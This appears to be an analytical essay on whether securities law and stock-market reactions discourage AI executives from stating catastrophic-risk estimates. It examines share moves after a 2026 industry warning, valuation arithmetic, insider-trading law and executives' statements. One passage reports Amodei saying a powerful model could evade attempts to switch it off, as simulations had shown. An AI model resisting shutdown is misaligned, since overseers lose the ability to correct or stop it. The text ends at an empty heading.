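A suit against General Motors shows how investors can use a regulator's records. In October 2023 a driverless car made by its subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account emerged only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan compared the regulatory record with Cruise's statements and ruled that the discrepancies were enough for investors to allege both falsity and intent. He dismissed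 the claim that Cruise had wrongly called its cars "fully driverless", but allowed a claim over its use of "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition.

The state reports are a limited check because regulators keep many of them confidential. Investors can read the published frameworks immediately, but they may see the summaries only through a leak, an official investigation, or a lawsuit of their own that survives long enough for a judge to order the company to produce them. The laws also contain little about the timing of disclosures in SEC filings. A company could report an incident to New York within 72 hours and lawfully wait until its next 10-Q to tell investors, if it said nothing misleading in the meantime.

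### The OpenAI whistleblower complaint

Securities law also restricts a company's power to silence its employees. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about agreements OpenAI had required its staff to sign. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower awards. They also objected that a ban on disparaging the company made no exception for reports of securities violations.

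SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. It also covers private companies. In September 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle a case under the rule, and Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle another.

OpenAI had begun to drop its non-disparagement terms before the complaint became public. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The company then released most former employees from those terms. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided them for all current and former staff. He said it had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which it had never used. OpenAI said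 its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The SEC has not publicly announced any case against OpenAI over the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had pressed the company about them, introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers, and SB 53 added protections for some safety employees in California.

The complaint concerned contracts and the threat of losing valuable shares, which probably did more to keep OpenAI's employees quiet than any rule about disclosure to investors. Rule 21F-17 protects a researcher who tells the SEC that her company lied to investors about a safety test, but not one who tells a newspaper that she thinks AI will kill everyone.

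## How share prices reacted to warnings

A shareholder suit usually follows a fall in the share price, so an executive who fears one needs to estimate how far a frank warning would move her company's shares. The best evidence comes from Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay calling on the industry to slow down. Chipmakers fell sharply, three of the biggest spenders on AI rose, and the American market fell by half a percent.

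### The first trading day after the essay

Altman and Musk had both backed Amodei by the time New York opened. Nvidia was down 3.2% at 9:45 that morning, according to Reuters, and closed down 3.36%. The fall cut its market value by about $177 billion, according to 郑 (2026), *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia pulled the S&P 500 index down more than any other company, but more shares in the index rose than fell, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

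Asian markets had already reacted, with South Korea's main index losing 3.26%, mostly because of its two giant chipmakers, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (2026). Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, were up about 2% in early trading in New York. Both companies and Microsoft closed up 2% or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* article. Software shares also did well, and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) reported a 3.3% gain in one software index.

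| Share, fund or index | Change at the close | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | AP |
| SK Hynix, maker of memory chips | −6.35% | The Korea Times |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Hindustan Times |
| iShares Semiconductor ETF, a chip fund | −5.3% | Asianet Newsable |
| VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a chip fund | −4.4% | Asianet Newsable |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | 郑 |
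| SpaceX | −2% | AP |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | AP |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | +2% or more each | Hindustan Times |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | +3.3% | RTTNews |
| CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company | +14% | Hindustan Times |

### Nvidia's abnormal return

The market's drop that day explains part of Nvidia's fall. Economists estimate that part with the share's beta, which measures how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. They subtract this estimate from the actual move to get the abnormal return.

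Estimates of Nvidia's beta vary with the period and index used, but in recent years they have generally been around 2. The S&P 500 fell 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so a beta of 2 predicts a fall of 0.96% for Nvidia. Nvidia fell 3.36%, so its abnormal return was −2.4%, or about $126 billion in market value. A beta of 1.5 gives −2.6% and a beta of 2.5 gives −2.2%, so the choice of beta matters little.

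This method slightly understates the effect because Nvidia is a large part of the index. If Nvidia makes up 7% of the S&P 500, its fall caused about half of the index's loss, and its abnormal return relative to the other companies was about −2.8%.

Nvidia's abnormal return on the day after the essay proves little by itself because it was not large by the share's usual standards. On 22 October Nvidia fell 4.4% while the S&P 500 fell 1.2%. With the same beta, that is an abnormal return of −2.0%, nearly as bad as on the day after the essay. *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributed the 22 October falls in AI shares to the cost of borrowing for data centers and to worries that prices had risen too far. On 27 August Nvidia had gained 8.74% after forecasting strong revenue growth. The evidence that something hit chipmakers in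 particular is that the chip index had its worst day since July.

The warnings may also have begun to affect prices before the essay. According to 郑, Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five sessions that ended on 14 September, so it had already fallen about 5% in the previous week. Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, resigned with his public warning that week. If his warning caused part of that 5% fall, Monday's fall alone understates the effect of the warnings. But the government also reported high inflation that week, and nobody can tell from the prices which had more effect.

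### Interest rates, oil and OpenAI's listing

Investors had other bad news that Monday. Traders put the chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later at about 90%. The yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5%, a level that, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*, analysts feared could threaten the rising stock market. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits and make data centers more expensive to finance, so AI companies are especially vulnerable to them.

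Rates explain little of the pattern in the table, though. Investors already expected the increase, and the ten-year yield ended the day within a few hundredths of a point of Friday's close. Software companies also depend on distant profits, and their shares rose.

Oil had a clearer effect on the market as a whole. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, then settled at $105.68, up 1% on the day. RTTNews attributed the market's moves mainly to oil, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq recovered more than half of its early loss as oil eased. Chipmakers did not recover with it. Reuters reported the chip index down about 6% in the morning, and it closed down 5.9%.

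OpenAI's postponed listing matters most for SoftBank. AP noted that the delay would hold up a potentially large inflow of cash to SoftBank and OpenAI's other early investors. It is impossible to separate the delay's effect on the 10.7% fall from that of the prospect of slower AI development, because both became known on the same Saturday, while markets were closed.

Some investors may have wanted an excuse to sell. Even after Monday's fall, the chip index was up 84% over the past year, and a strategist quoted by the Hindustan Times said anyone looking for a reason to reduce a large holding "got a good one over the weekend".

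### Catastrophe or lower spending on chips

If investors had raised their estimate of the chance that AI destroys civilisation, nearly every share should have fallen. Alphabet and Microsoft, which build frontier models, would be destroyed along with Nvidia. So would healthcare companies and makers of household goods, yet shares in both of those groups rose in early trading.

An expectation of slower AI development fits the share prices better. Nvidia loses revenue if Microsoft and Alphabet build fewer data centers, while those two companies save money. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies would "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their costs fell, as happened at Amazon when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.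 A Barclays strategist quoted in Yicai asked whether companies would cut capital spending for the sake of safer AI.

Software shares had been falling for months because investors feared AI would replace the companies' products, so a slower pace of AI was good news for them too. Cybersecurity shares rose because investors expected more demand for protection against AI-driven attacks. Their rise is the only sign that investors took some of the danger itself seriously, and it reflected a kind of harm that customers survive and pay to prevent.

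Many investors also doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and others expected competition with China to keep spending high. Trump dismissed the calls for restraint the same day. An investment columnist found no request in the essay to buy fewer chips (finanzen.at, *Anthropic Just Asked the AI Industry to Slow Down*, 2026). These declines may therefore understate how far chipmakers' shares would fall under a binding agreement to slow down.

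This complicates the claim that candor harms shareholders. Amodei's essay combined a warning with a proposal to slow the industry, and prices moved as one would expect if investors were reacting to the proposal. An executive who gave only a p(doom) would be giving investors only the warning, which seems to have mattered less to them.

The companies whose leaders spoke did not consistently lose value. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, affirmed that weekend that development needed to be curbed, and Alphabet's shares rose. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported Amodei, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*. Microsoft published its draft policy on human control of AI on the Monday, and its shares rose too. SpaceX's shares fell 2% after Musk agreed with Amodei. Nvidia lost the most in dollars, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that day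 that the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety.

### The following weeks

The Nasdaq rose 0.7% that week, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026), although the Dow Jones average of thirty large companies fell 1.7%. On Monday 21 September the Nasdaq closed at a record 27,122, about 3% above its level before the essay. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reported that chip shares led the gains, with Intel up 12.2%.

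| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September (last close before the essay) | 7,656.98 | 26,333.03 |
| 14 September | 7,619.98 | 26,186.41 |
| 21 September | 7,764.70 | 27,122.09 |
| 28 September | 7,683.69 | 26,820.38 |

The Nasdaq set another record on 22 September. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq reaches record high close, AI stocks rally* attributed the rise in chip shares partly to the popularity of Meta's new AI assistant, Muse. By 28 September, bond yields had reached their highest level since 2007 and pushed shares down again, but both indexes were still above their levels before the essay (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026*, 2026). The Nasdaq set another record on 5 October (dpa-AFX, *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Jumps To New Record Closing High*, 2026).

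The essay may have had a lasting effect despite the quick recovery. Oil was falling and Muse was selling, so chip shares might have risen further without the warnings. But an executive who watched only the price would have seen it recover within days. Anyone who sold Nvidia in alarm on the Monday, or sued over the fall, would have struggled to prove a lasting loss.

### Other warnings, other days

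Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, all signed the statement on extinction risk published on 30 May 2023. Nvidia's shares rose about 3% that day, briefly taking the company's value above $1 trillion for the first time, while the S&P 500 hardly moved. The rise is not evidence that warnings help share prices, because Nvidia had published a very strong sales forecast the week before and investors were still buying in response. But if a warning of human extinction from the leaders of the main laboratories had frightened many investors, it should have had some visible effect on the price. The statement asked governments and companies to treat the danger as a priority and did not ask anyone to build less.

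On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which warned of "existential risks to humanity". American share indexes rose that day. NDTV Profit attributed the rise in a headline to interest in the offering and falling oil prices. That day's prices are a poor measure of how investors reacted to the warning, because newspapers had already reported the same language from the draft about four weeks earlier.

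Anthropic's own share price seems a more direct test. The company set a range of $70 to $78 a share, then raised the price to $83 and sold about 155 million more shares than planned. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, a third above the offer price. The shares closed just above $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

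Those numbers cannot be used to work out how much the warning lowered the share price, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have sold the same shares for without it. Everyone who bought at $83 could already have read the warning, so the first-day gain reflects other things, such as how cautiously the banks had set the price. The Tech Portal reported that $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, compared with the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. The warnings probably do not explain that gap either, since the press had already reported them when people were discussing the higher figure.

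Investors could also punish Anthropic by withholding funding. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, the company was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to IBTimes Australia. Nvidia lost $177 billion of market value that day, partly because of Amodei's essay, but still bought Anthropic shares in the private placement two months later.

### What economists have looked for

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for signs that investors expected catastrophic AI in the bond market, where the effect should be easier to see than in share prices. They reasoned that people save less if they expect to be dead or far richer soon. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates, after inflation, to attract savings. Long-term rates were low in early 2023, so they concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or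 kill everyone within about thirty years.

Interest rates were much higher by late 2026, which on this reasoning might suggest that investors had changed their minds. The press gave more ordinary reasons, such as the oil shock, inflation and government debt. The yields newspapers quote also include compensation for expected inflation, whereas the argument is about real rates, which exclude it.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stay lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means investors either expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, including extinction and great abundance, were less likely. Bond yields can't distinguish between the two extremes, because expecting either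 one makes people less willing to save. The sample covers only two years, during which the central bank changed interest rates a great deal.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, argued in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that the risk of a disaster could support the price of AI shares. If investors feared that AI would ruin most people's incomes but make its owners rich, they would want to hold AI shares as insurance, and would pay more for them as that outcome came to seem more likely. By this reasoning, a warning about mass unemployment or concentrated wealth could raise AI share prices. The argument does not apply to extinction, because no share can insure against it.

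None of this work measures how share prices react when a chief executive states her own estimate. It does suggest that much of the market had given extreme outcomes little weight, so a warning that investors believed might move prices a lot.

### What a 10% chance of ruin would be worth

If a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate, its value equals next year's payout divided by the gap between the discount rate (the yearly return investors require) and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 9% and growth of 5%, the gap is 4 percentage points, and the company is worth 25 times next year's payout.

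Adding a 10% chance that a disaster makes the shares worthless within ten years cuts their value by about 21%. If the danger is the same each year, the annual chance h must satisfy (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives h = 1.05%. Expected payouts shrink by that much every year, so the gap widens from 4% to 5.05%, and the value falls to 4 ÷ 5.05, or 79% of what it was. A company worth $1.5 trillion would lose more than $300 billion.

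That result depends on the assumptions that investors previously saw no danger, believe the executive completely, and expect the danger to continue at the same rate forever. The table changes these assumptions one or two at a time.

| Ten-year chance of ruin that investors assume, before and after | Fall in value |
|---|---|
| None, then 10% | 21% |
| None, then 10%, with the danger ending after ten years | 8% |
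| 8%, then 10% | 4% |
| None, then 1% | 2.4% |
| 8%, then 8.2% | Under 0.5% |

The fourth row matches Nvidia's abnormal return on 14 September, but this is a coincidence, since a general rise in the odds of ruin would have lowered Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices as well. The last row is probably closest to what would happen if an executive repeated a figure that researchers and other executives had already given. A fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary movements of a share like Nvidia's.

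The row for a temporary danger matters because most people who give a p(doom) do not mean a permanent one. They tend to think the next decade or two will decide whether people learn to control advanced AI. On that view, if the world survives that period, later years are safe, and the loss is less than half as large.

The effect on the share price could be smaller still, for two reasons. Extinction would wipe out other investments too, so only the survivable part of the 10% should affect the price of one share relative to another. An executive who calls AI dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. If that leads them to raise their growth forecast by one percentage point, the gap returns almost to 4% and the price hardly changes. Anthropic's critics are referring to this effect when they complain of "doom marketing".

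The loss could also be larger than 21%. Fast-growing companies have a narrower gap, and with a gap of 2%, the same 10% chance would cut the value by about a third. If an executive announced a plan along with her estimate, such as halting a new model for a year, she would directly change the payouts, and investors might sell even if they didn't share her beliefs.

### Moving a price and manipulating it

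Under securities law, manipulation requires deception, though executives sometimes speak as if any remark that moves the share price might be illegal. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the Supreme Court described manipulation as a technical term for practices that mislead investors by artificially affecting trading, such as buying and selling the same shares to create an appearance of demand. A sincere warning gives investors more information, so it is not manipulation even if the shares lose a fifth of their value.

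Tesla is the standard contrast. On 7 August 2018 Musk tweeted that he was considering taking the company private at $420 a share and added, "Funding secured." Tesla's shares jumped. The SEC sued him the following month, alleging that he had not discussed the main terms, including the price, with any source of funding. Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. In 2023 a jury cleared him in a separate shareholder suit, although the judge had already ruled that the posts were false.

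"Funding secured" was a claim that a particular investor had committed money, and unlike a p(doom), it could be checked against records. The nearest equivalent from an AI executive would be falsely claiming, for example, that regulators were about to shut down a competitor or that a rival's model had escaped.

Selling shares before publishing a warning creates a legal risk that publishing alone does not. Suppose the chief executive of a listed laboratory finishes an alarming essay on Thursday, sells $50 million of her company's shares on Friday and publishes on Saturday. The essay is true, and the shares fall 8% on Monday. She has avoided a $4 million loss by selling to people who did not know about the essay. Her lawyers could argue that an opinion about the future of AI is not material, but Monday's fall would be strong evidence against them. The SEC could seek the $4 million plus a penalty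 of up to three times that amount.

The legal position is less obvious if an executive bets against another company. Amodei could have guessed that his essay would hurt chipmakers. If he had sold Nvidia shares short before publishing it, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, he would have owed Nvidia's shareholders no duty. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on information that belongs to someone he owes a duty to, which in that case was his law firm and its client. An essay about Anthropic's plans would draw on Anthropic's information, so its board would have had to know about the trade and agree to it.

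Courts have applied that reasoning to trades in the shares of a similar company. Matthew Panuwat learned that his employer, a drug company, was about to be acquired, and he bought options in a competitor whose share price he expected to rise. In April 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading. An AI company's staff could face the same accusation if they used confidential information from their employer to trade Nvidia shares.

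An executive can protect herself by not trading, or by committing in advance to a schedule of sales. Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, directors and officers must generally wait at least 90 days after adopting such a schedule before the first sale. These precautions matter at companies where insiders sell often, such as Nvidia, where IBTimes Australia counted roughly $839 million of insider sales in the three months before the essay. If Huang published a grim estimate of his own, lawyers would look first at who had sold shares and when they had decided to sell.

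Amodei could not easily have profited that way after Anthropic's listing, because the company's founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal. Until that period ends, any warning that lowers Anthropic's share price also lowers the value of his own holding. This protects him from an accusation of insider trading but also gives him a financial reason to say less.

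## How executives under different legal constraints have spoken

If securities law or the stock market keeps AI executives quiet, heads of private laboratories should speak more frankly than heads of listed companies, because they have no daily share price to protect and face much less risk of a class action. Executives should also become quieter after their companies go public. An executive can reasonably be counted as frank if they have given a probability of catastrophe, or have said plainly that AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control.

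### Private laboratories and listed companies

The table gives one statement from each of nine AI leaders, all made before the events of September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the only one not yet mentioned, leads Microsoft's development of its own AI models.

| Speaker | Company at the time | Occasion | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, private | *The Logan Bartlett Show*, October 2023 | A 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
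| Sam Altman | OpenAI, private | StrictlyVC event, January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Elon Musk | Tesla, listed; xAI, private | Abundance Summit, March 2024 | About a 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind, part of listed Alphabet | Lex Fridman's podcast, July 2025 | No figure, but the risk is above zero and probably not negligible |
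| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet, listed | Lex Fridman's podcast, June 2025 | The underlying risk is "pretty high", but he trusts humanity to meet it |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft, listed | Bloomberg interview, December 2025 | Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from human control |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft, listed | *Wired* interview, June 2023 | "Not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving |
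| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, listed | VivaTech conference, June 2025 | He disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook (now Meta), listed | Facebook live broadcast, July 2017 | Spreading "doomsday scenarios" is "pretty irresponsible" |

The evidence fits the first prediction fairly well. Both heads of private laboratories pass the test. Among the seven executives who worked for listed companies, Musk passes easily, Hassabis passes because he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Pichai comes close. Nadella, Huang and Zuckerberg played down or dismissed the danger.

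Musk is the main difficulty for the prediction. When he gave his figure, Tesla had been publicly traded for almost fourteen years, and his settlement with the SEC over the "Funding secured" tweet required a Tesla lawyer to approve in advance his posts on specified subjects that might matter to shareholders. Few chief executives had more reason to worry about a securities regulator. But he is an unusual case, because he has ignored lawyers' advice on many subjects. His AI laboratory was also private at the time, so Tesla's investors had less reason to treat the remark as news about their own company.

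The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because people who already feared advanced AI founded the two private laboratories. Altman wrote in 2015, the year OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei left OpenAI over differences about safety, according to a Reuters profile in The Straits Times, *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. Both men would probably have talked about the danger at a listed company too. Microsoft, Nvidia and Facebook grew out of software, graphics chips and social networking, and nobody chose their chief executives for their views on extinction.

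Altman's later record suggests that something other than legal status affects how executives talk. In June 2025 he published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that was mostly about abundance and mentioned alignment as a problem to solve along the way. OpenAI was still private, as it had been when he spoke of "lights out", but by then it had gained hundreds of millions of users and needed much more capital.

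Amodei's and Musk's statements are also less comparable than they look because they describe different outcomes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, describes Amodei's 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words in 2023 were broader and would cover a disaster that most people survived. Musk was talking about the end of humanity. Although the two ranges overlap, Amodei may consider extinction much less likely than Musk does.

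### The weekend of 12 September 2026

Other AI leaders took sides within two days of Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right", according to Business Today's *If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing*. SpaceX had listed three months earlier, so Musk was by then running two listed companies. Hassabis also backed a slower pace, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026).

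In his response, posted on Sunday 13 September, Nadella wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and is under human control, and he welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right". He also supported placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and wanted the industry to build mechanisms that would make this "more than just talk". NDTV's *Not Worth Pursuing If* noted that he was not calling for a halt. His position had still shifted a great deal since 2023, when he told *Wired* that he was not at all worried, while Microsoft's legal position had not changed.

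Executives had more legal reason than usual to be cautious that weekend. Support for slower development bears on a company's plans and spending, which investors care about more than an abstract probability, and share prices moved the next day as if investors had reacted to the proposal. Nadella and Musk posted anyway, and because anyone could read their posts, there was little risk of the selective disclosure that Regulation FD prohibits.

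Musk gave up little by supporting the warning. He announced no changes at his own companies, and on the Sunday he said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would launch Nvidia-powered AI servers into space the following year, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. Neither he nor Nadella gave a probability in these posts. The weekend's posts are therefore good evidence that heads of listed companies can publicly support a warning, but weaker evidence that they will give their own probability estimates.

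Huang and Zuckerberg, who both head listed companies, argued against broad slowdowns and favoured safeguards that would let development continue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Huang said he admired the courage of Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

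Microsoft, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta are all subject to the same SEC rules, so those rules can't explain why two of their leaders supported Amodei and two did not. Commercial interest explains Huang's position better, because Nvidia earns its money from the spending that a slowdown would cut. It explains Zuckerberg's less well, because Meta buys chips and its shares rose that Monday along with Microsoft's.

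### Before and after a listing

The second prediction compares each executive with his earlier self, so differences in who founded which company don't affect the comparison. Suleyman is an early test because he moved from a private company to a listed one. In September 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI, he told *MIT Technology Review* that the talk of existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction". He joined Microsoft in March 2024, and by the end of 2025 he was discussing systems that might escape control and promising that Microsoft would not build them. He became more outspoken after the move, which is the opposite of the prediction. AI improved a great deal in those two years, which is a more likely cause than the change of employer.

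While Anthropic was private and had no public plans to list, Amodei gave the 10–25% range, and in September 2025 he told an Axios event that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

The second stage began when Anthropic submitted its draft registration on 1 June 2026, and the evidence from it is mixed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how Amodei softened his forecast about jobs. In May 2025 he had said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In an essay of June 2026 he wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom", though he still thought "enduring job loss" possible. The timing fits the second prediction, but unemployment is not catastrophic risk, and Amodei may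 have softened his forecast because it had not come true after a year.

Amodei became more outspoken about catastrophic risk. In a television interview broadcast the day after his essay was published, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the technology's risks, as quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that he exempted Anthropic from the charge. He also said that a sufficiently powerful model could evade attempts to switch it off, and that simulations had already shown this. He gave the interview at the same stage of the offering process at which Salesforce had delayed its listing because of a newspaper profile.

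In a CNN interview around the same time, however, Amodei declined to give a number when Anderson Cooper asked what probability he would put on extinction. He replied that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path and "could be even higher than that" on the wrong one.

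This refusal is the best evidence in Amodei's record for the securities explanation. He had answered much the same question with a number in 2023 and again in 2025, when his objection to numbers would have applied equally. A lawyer preparing a prospectus with no probability in it would have welcomed the change. But he did not soften his message. In the same interview he said, of Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Listeners learned that he thought the danger could exceed one in ten if the industry chose badly. If lawyers did ask him to avoid a figure, the request changed little besides the form of his answer.

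The third stage began on 19 November. In his listing-day remarks, Amodei named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as dangers. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". That week he also repeated his warning that people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, according to Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. His 30 November essay described the delayed training run.

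His listing-day promise carried more legal risk than a p(doom) would have, because a probability is an opinion, while "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" is a statement of the company's plans. If Anthropic rushed out a model in 2027 and emails showed that its managers had never meant to wait, shareholders could quote the promise in their complaint. An executive concerned mainly with securities liability would have given the percentage and left out the promise.

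These three weeks or less are too short to show whether a listing changes what Amodei says. The quiet period lasts until mid-December, and he has not yet held a quarterly earnings call or had to explain a sharp fall in the share price. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic, as a listed company, will find it harder to justify slowing model development to shareholders who want returns. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Shareholders can complain, but the founders and the trust control the key votes.

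Musk's record since SpaceX listed on 12 June is a little longer, at almost six months. In that time he has said "Dario is right" but, as far as press coverage shows, has given no new probability of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that he has become quieter, because he gives such figures only occasionally. The listing also changed less for him than for Amodei, because he had answered to Tesla's shareholders since before the AI boom and he controls the vote at SpaceX.

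### Hubinger's estimate

One of the frankest statements of 2026 came from an Anthropic employee while the company was registering its shares. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Anthropic had submitted its draft registration three months before his statement and filed publicly 47 days after it.

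Most headlines omitted Hubinger's caveat. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he said that the risk from current models is low, citing Anthropic's own risk report, and that he is concerned about future systems able to improve themselves. Anthropic had not responded when the article appeared. The article interprets the silence as a sign that events had overtaken the company, since banks running a large offering normally spend money to suppress such headlines.

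Hubinger doesn't sign the registration statement, and his percentage is a personal opinion, so a lawyer could tolerate it. In the next sentence, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. An adviser who wanted silence would have wanted that sentence removed first, because it describes the company itself. It stayed in the press for weeks, and within days Amodei was on television largely agreeing with Coxon. Anthropic is not known to have disciplined Hubinger.

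He was not the only employee to speak. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Employees risk less than chief executives under securities law, as Regulation FD illustrates, but they differ in other ways, since they do not have to reassure customers, raise money or negotiate with governments.

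### The reasons people give for holding back

A search of press coverage, most of it from September to November 2026, found no executive, lawyer or former employee who named securities law or share prices as the reason an AI leader stays silent about catastrophic risk. The closest was a general observation by the journalist who writes State of AI, about banks suppressing headlines. Anthropic cited the quiet-period rules when it declined to answer a newspaper's questions, but those questions were about other subjects.

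A count of zero is weak evidence, because legal advice is confidential and executives who follow it have little reason to say so. Saying "my lawyers won't let me tell you how dangerous this is" would alarm investors more than most estimates of the probability of catastrophe would. Former employees are better witnesses because they no longer have to protect the company.

Coxon is the most useful of them because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he said that executives and researchers hold back in public and are much more candid in private. Mediafax's *Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului*, a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP, similarly describes calm in front of the press and fear in private. This supports the claim that executives say less than they believe.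 But Coxon saw this behavior at two private companies, and for most of those three years neither was registering shares. He did not blame securities law in either account.

His reliability has been questioned. Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped arrange his media appearances, although he had told a Fox News host that he had not worked with third parties on his campaign. Asianet Newsable points out that the report does not challenge his claims about the risk. An organised publicity campaign would give him a motive to exaggerate the gap between public and private views, but Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, confirmed at least his account of the private views.

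Other people have given only non-legal reasons for reticence. Amodei said that too much of the industry had wanted to present the technology as positively as possible, which is a concern about image. Hassabis told Fridman that putting a figure on the risk would imply a precision nobody has. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study which found that AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear damage to their reputations. Shareholders do not hear internal meetings, so disclosure rules do not explain this silence, and the same fear may well keep some of these workers quiet in interviews.

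### Rival explanations

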